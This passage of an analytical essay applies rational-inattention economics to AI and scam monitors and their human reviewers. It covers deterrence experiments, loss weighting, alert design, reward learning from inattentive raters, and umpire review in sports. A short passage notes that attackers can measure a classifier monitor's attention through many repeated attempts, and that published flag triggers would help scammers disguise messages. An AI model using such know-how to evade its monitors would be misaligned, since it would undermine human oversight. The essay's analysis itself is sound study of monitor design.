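When the cost of attention to individual output rose, wages became more equal and increased on average. Mu and colleagues suggest that underpaying an able worker reduces the manager's profit more than overpaying a weak one, so a manager who can't tell them apart errs toward overpaying. Average worker welfare rose and profit fell, but the most able workers were worse off.

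Making effort harder for the manager to monitor had the opposite effect. Workers get no extra pay for effort in the hour they make it. But if the manager isn't watching effort, a weak worker can pass for an able one by trying harder, so the able workers try harder too, to stay ahead. The ranking and wages end up about the same as before, but everyone works harder and the manager keeps the extra output. This happened only when the manager could still observe individual output fairly easily.

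The manager would therefore profit from a promise never to watch effort. Without one, it doesn't keep to that policy, because watching lets it set better wages within any single run. This manager would want to commit to watching less, unlike the inspector in the inspection game, who wanted to commit to inspecting more.

The workers here are programs with utility functions that the researchers chose, so the results are weak evidence about real offices. The mechanism could still matter for a monitor with a separate processing penalty for each source. If the penalty is high for reading the text of a message and low for checking the sender's account, scammers have a reason to buy old accounts with good histories. Honest sellers might then have to spend more on looking established, without giving the monitor any more information than before.

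### Do people anticipate each other's attention?

The inspection game assumes that violators know how attentive the monitor is. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, tested whether people can work this out. His 100 subjects looked at grids of red and blue dots and judged which color was more common. On their own, they were right 84% of the time with an easy grid and 61% with a hard one.

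They then played a game in pairs. The grid's main color determined which player would get 90 points from a deal and which would get 10. If either player rejected the deal, each got 30. A player should be warier of an opponent with an easy grid, because someone who can see the colors clearly accepts mostly the deals that favor them. Each subject played 120 rounds without feedback and always knew which kind of grid the opponent had.

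Subjects responded strongly to their own grid. When it was easy, they accepted good deals about 50 percentage points more often than bad deals, compared with 15 points when it was hard. The opponent's grid made almost no difference. In a follow-up, subjects played against a computer that behaved like the average earlier opponent, and they knew its strategy. They then took more care to reject bad deals when the computer was well informed. Spurlino concludes that people can respond to another player's attention but have great trouble predicting it.

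If that holds for violators, a monitor with 95% recall may fail to deter people who don't know that figure. Publishing it would have the same effect on them as the known strategy had on Spurlino's subjects. The operator can do this while keeping secret what triggers a flag, since revealing the triggers would help scammers disguise their messages.

Spurlino contrasts his result with an experiment by Almog and Martin (2024), in which people did adjust. A seller knew whether a product was worth 50 or 100 points, and the buyer could find out by adding up 20 numbers. Sellers could charge the same high price for a poor product as for a good one. When they lost less from a refused sale, they did this 55% of the time instead of 44%. Buyers facing the high price became more accurate. They turned down fewer good products and seemed to accept fewer poor ones, although the second change could have been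 due to chance. Spurlino's explanation is that these buyers had to anticipate only a pricing decision, which is easier than anticipating how much another person has learned.

However, the buyers did not behave as the Shannon cost predicts. Under that cost, the chance that a flagged item is bad shouldn't change when bad items become more common. Refusing a product corresponds to flagging it, but the share of refused products that were poor rose from 58% to 71%. The violation rates in the table above depend on that chance staying constant, so they could be wrong even for an inspector who responds sensibly. The buyers' choices fit a model in which the cost of information doesn't depend on the base rate.

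People who attack AI systems may come closer to correct beliefs than Spurlino's subjects did, because they can try again. The testers who looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers made hundreds of thousands of attempts and could see which ones got through. With that many tries, an attacker can measure a monitor's attention instead of having to reason about it. The monitor can't measure the attackers in the same way, because it gets little information about the attempts it passes.

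## What if the person reading the monitor's output has limited attention?

A monitor's flags usually go to a person, who may have only seconds to decide what to do about each one. The designs discussed so far penalize the monitor for the attention it uses. When the reader's attention is the constraint, the designer has to decide how much detail the monitor should report, and whether to train it differently for someone who won't use all that detail. People with limited attention also supply many of the labels that monitors learn from.

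### Learn the probabilities, then apply the penalties

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans, asks whether a designer should build the user's penalties for errors into the training loss or train for accurate probabilities and apply the penalties afterwards. Gans proves that applying them afterwards serves the user at least as well, whatever decision the user faces, if four conditions hold:

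1. Training acts as if it minimizes $\mathbb{E}[H(Q)] + C(Q)$. Here $Q$ is the posterior the predictor reaches on an item, $H$ is the lowest expected loss at that posterior, and $C$ is a cost of learning.
2. Building in the penalties makes extra information less valuable in training. Formally, $H$ with the penalties minus $H$ without them is a convex function of the posterior.
3. One predictor's posteriors are a blurred version of the other's, so that it makes sense to ask which predictor knows more.
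4. The user can apply the best threshold without effort.

The proof uses two inequalities, which hold because each predictor is the best one for its own loss. Adding them cancels $C$, as in the test on the pneumonia networks, and the second condition then implies that the predictor with built-in penalties did not learn more. A user who always picks the best action is never worse off with more information.

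The second condition can easily fail when bad items are rare. Suppose the designer weights bad items by 1.98 and harmless ones by 0.02, a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1. By Gans's formulas, the incentive to make finer distinctions nearly doubles for items with almost no chance of being bad, stays the same for items with a 1% chance, and falls by more than 80% for items with a 10% chance. The weighted predictor may then learn more about some items and less about others. Scaling down both weights until neither exceeds 1 restores the condition but also weakens the incentive to learn relative to $C$. For a monitor of rare events, the theorem is therefore less conclusive than it seems, and experiments like those of Autor and colleagues, where weighting backfired, are better evidence.

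The theorem also assumes that the prediction is the user's only information. If a reviewer also reads the message, the result holds only under a stronger condition.

### When a two-level alert is better

Gans's exception drops the fourth condition. The user now pays an attention price $\lambda$ for each unit of information in the prediction, and has only two options, which are to use the prediction as it comes or to ignore it and act on the base rate. If both predictors are worth using, the less informative one is better when

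$$\lambda > \lambda^* = \frac{\text{decision value lost}}{\text{information saved}}.$$

Suppose a detailed risk score sorts a thousand marketplace messages into four groups:

| Risk score | Messages | Scams | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 850 | 10 | Pass |
| 8.9% | 45 | 4 | Pass |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | Delete |
| 95% | 80 | 76 | Delete |

A reader who uses this score processes 324 bits and earns 411 points, at 5 points per scam caught and minus 1 per false alarm. Suppose that a monitor with the penalties built in can't separate all four groups. It raises the same alert for the 8.9% and 95% groups and passes the rest. This is the quick monitor from the opening example, whose alerts earn 355 points and carry 214 bits. Using the alert instead of the score loses the reader 56 points and reduces processing by 110 bits, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.51 points per bit.

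| Reader's attention price (points per bit) | Net points, detailed score | Net points, two-level alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 330 | 302 |
| 1 | 87 | 141 |
| 1.5 | 0 (reader ignores it) | 35 |
| 2 | 0 (reader ignores it) | 0 (reader ignores it) |

In the third row, the better-informed monitor is useless because reading its score takes more effort than the score is worth. Gans offers this as an explanation of why people ignore accurate predictions.

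But the designer can get a two-level alert without retraining the monitor. Splitting the detailed score at 17%, the risk above which flagging is worthwhile in the marketplace, gives an alert on 105 messages, 86 of them scams. This alert still earns 411 points and carries only 293 bits, so it beats the detailed score if there is any penalty per bit. Gans makes the same point, that risk buckets or explicit recommendations can often save attention without losing what the monitor learned in training.

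With a penalty of one point per bit, this alert nets 118 points, still less than the quick monitor's 141. That ranking depends on giving more accurate alerts a larger penalty for the reader's attention, but a red light takes the same effort to read however accurate the detector is. If all two-level alerts take equal effort to read, the alert derived from the detailed score is better whatever the penalty per bit. The exception is therefore a good reason to simplify the display, but a weak reason to change the training.

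What the monitor should display changes when starting a review takes a fixed amount of effort. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a decision maker in this position. The best advice then depends on where a review starts or stops being worthwhile, and it can group cases that would call for opposite actions if no review were possible. In the marketplace, a single "please check" alert could cover messages with a 10% chance of being a scam and messages with a 30% chance, even though a reader who couldn't check would let the first kind through and delete the second.

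In an experiment reported in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), professional loan specialists made better decisions with a coarse signal than with either a continuous risk score or the loan application alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the signal's threshold from theory. Their earlier registered design, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024), showed each participant a binary AI signal, a probability or no signal, and used several thresholds for the binary signal. They designed the method to counter cognitive biases, though, and people who misread probabilities could benefit from a simpler signal even if their attention were unlimited.

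The same doubt applies to the radiologists whom Gans cites as motivation. Agarwal, Salz and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. They attribute the lack of improvement to errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same case. The radiologists also took longer when they had a prediction to consider, so effort may have played some part.

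### Raters who miss the difference

Many AI systems learn from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A chosen over B})}{P(\text{B chosen over A})} = r_A - r_B.$$

If raters split evenly, the model concludes that the answers are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the right-hand side with

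$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem to a rater who had taken in everything relevant, $\beta$ is the attention this comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for longer answers. This is the logistic formula for an inattentive detector again, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. (Xing uses the theory as motivation and studies this simpler equation in its own right.) An even split can now also mean that one answer is much better and nobody noticed.

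If every comparison gets the same attention and there are no defaults, the scores only change scale. When attention varies, the fitted model can put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps C contains a mistake that stands out beside B, which has nearly the same wording, but is hard to spot beside A. The log-odds in favor of the better answer are $\varepsilon$ for A against B, $\varepsilon$ for A against C and $5\varepsilon$ for B against C. For small $\varepsilon$ and equal numbers of each comparison, the fit is close to least squares. Setting C's score to zero gives

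$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon,$$

so $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$. The model ranks B above A. The table shows the exact fit at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where A scores 0.98 and B scores 1.11.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention β | Raters who pick the better answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
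| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

A majority picks the better answer in every comparison, but the model still puts the top two in the wrong order, because B's one lopsided win counts for more than A's two narrow ones. More votes won't fix this, because no set of scores can match these log-odds. Score differences always add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, whereas these log-odds add up to $5\varepsilon$.

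A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either, since Xing proves that choices alone can't separate quality, attention and defaults. Low attention also makes each label less informative, so halving attention that is already low roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better.

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true ($p = 0.008$). The Bradley–Terry model is therefore wrong for these votes, but the misfit is small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after correction for sampling noise.

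Limited attention may not be the cause. The votes come from many raters and cover many prompts, and combining them can also create loops. The platform also chose which models to compare. The excess was largest for coding prompts, though not significant there, and absent for mathematics, even though mathematics also takes effort to check. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06.

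The other case study reanalyzes 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference in closeness is known. Some people's choices responded to this difference six times as strongly as others', which could reflect eyesight as well as attention. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

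Xing therefore recommends recording response times and helping raters pay more attention to comparisons where differences are hard to see. Response times are a promising but untested way to distinguish an overlooked flaw from a near-tie. A rater who overlooks a subtle flaw may answer quickly, which would reveal the difference, or may hesitate as long as they would over a near-tie.

The problem is harder to notice in a monitor. If the people who label its training messages overlook disguised scams, the monitor learns to classify disguised scams as harmless. Its measured recall can still be high, because the labels used for testing contain the same mistakes.

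### Umpires who can be overruled

Sports provide some of the best field data on how reviewers respond to higher stakes. Since 2006, tennis players at major tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, can overrule it. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it.

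Umpires are embarrassed when any wrong call is overruled, but a wrong "out" call is worse because it stops a rally that should have continued. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it. Rational inattention predicts that umpires will call more close balls in, and will look more carefully if mistakes now matter more to them.

The evidence for the shift in calls is fairly good. Umpires called "in" on 42.8% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line before review and 49.0% after it. Their error rate rose from about 25% to 33.5% on balls that landed just out, and fell on balls that landed just in. This reversal is 14.5 percentage points ($p = 0.034$), but it falls to 10.2 points and is no longer significant when the comparison includes only tournaments played both with and without review.

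The evidence that umpires looked more carefully is weak. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, errors fell by 1.1 percentage points, about 8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. In 2024, Almog and colleagues presented this as an improvement consistent with rational inattention, and fitted a model in which umpires came to care twice as much about wrong "out" calls. The main text of their November 2026 revision omits the model and treats the shift from wrong "out" calls to wrong "in" calls as the main finding. An umpire could produce that shift by calling "in" more often when unsure, without looking any more carefully.

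The shift in umpires' calls also changes the value of review. If umpires had kept making the same calls, corrections would have removed 3.68 errors per 100 close calls. With the shift, the figure is 4.86. But if a wrong "in" does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out", review is less valuable with the shift than without it. An operator who audits the people reading a monitor's alerts should therefore check which errors become more common, as well as the total number.

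Baseball shows a similar pattern. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies 4.1 million ball and strike calls from 2015 to 2026, the year Major League Baseball let players challenge them. That year, umpires' line between balls and strikes moved towards the automated one faster than before, but their consistency in applying it mostly continued its earlier trend. The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, which could account for some of the movement. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their calls near the corrected edge, but the adjustment didn't consistently last into the next game.

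Baseball players have a limited capacity to challenge calls, since each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails. They won 54% of their 8,447 challenges but left many wrong calls unchallenged. Some of this restraint may be sensible, because a challenge could be worth more later. But umpires then get no correction on most of their mistakes, like a monitor that gets feedback only on the items it flagged.

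*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people relied on others to pay attention for them. Changing subjects' incentives changed their accuracy, but few people consistently predicted even the direction of the change. Someone who relies on several reviewers may therefore trust the wrong ones.

### More alerts and better advice

When a monitor raises many alerts, time spent reviewing one delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay among the drawbacks of a longer review in its model of people who check AI outputs. Reviewers in the model check fewer outputs when the queue is congested, and more when errors do more harm or review is more effective. In the simplest textbook queue, the extra waiting caused by longer reviews rises 45-fold when faster arrivals take a reviewer from being busy half the time to 90% of the time. A monitor with a higher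 false-alarm rate can therefore lead the reviewer to miss a larger share of the scams it flags.

This is a prediction, but *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) provides some related data from people responding to AI alerts in a time-critical task. Their beliefs at the end of a trial were less accurate when the trial contained four events than when it was simpler ($p = 0.011$), and became more accurate with practice. More events make a task harder in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of alerts.

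The closest measurements on base rates come from laboratory experiments, and the results are mixed. Dean's subjects partly followed the theory when one answer became more likely, but the buyers in Almog and Martin's experiment did not behave as the Shannon cost predicts.

People may pay less attention when the AI's advice is better. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's summary of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

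If that account is right, it is evidence about the form of the attention cost. With a Shannon cost and correct beliefs about the AI, better advice may make a recruiter look less, but it can't make the final decisions worse on average, because the recruiter stops looking only when the advice alone leaves them at least as certain as looking would have. With a fixed cost per check, better advice can make decisions worse. Suppose a wrong decision loses 20 points, and a check takes 3 points' worth of effort and always reveals the truth. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, skipping the check loses 4 points on average, so the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, skipping loses 2 points on average, so the recruiter checks nothing and makes mistakes on 10% of applications. The recruiter is better off after counting the effort saved, but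 the employer, who cares only about the decisions, is worse off.
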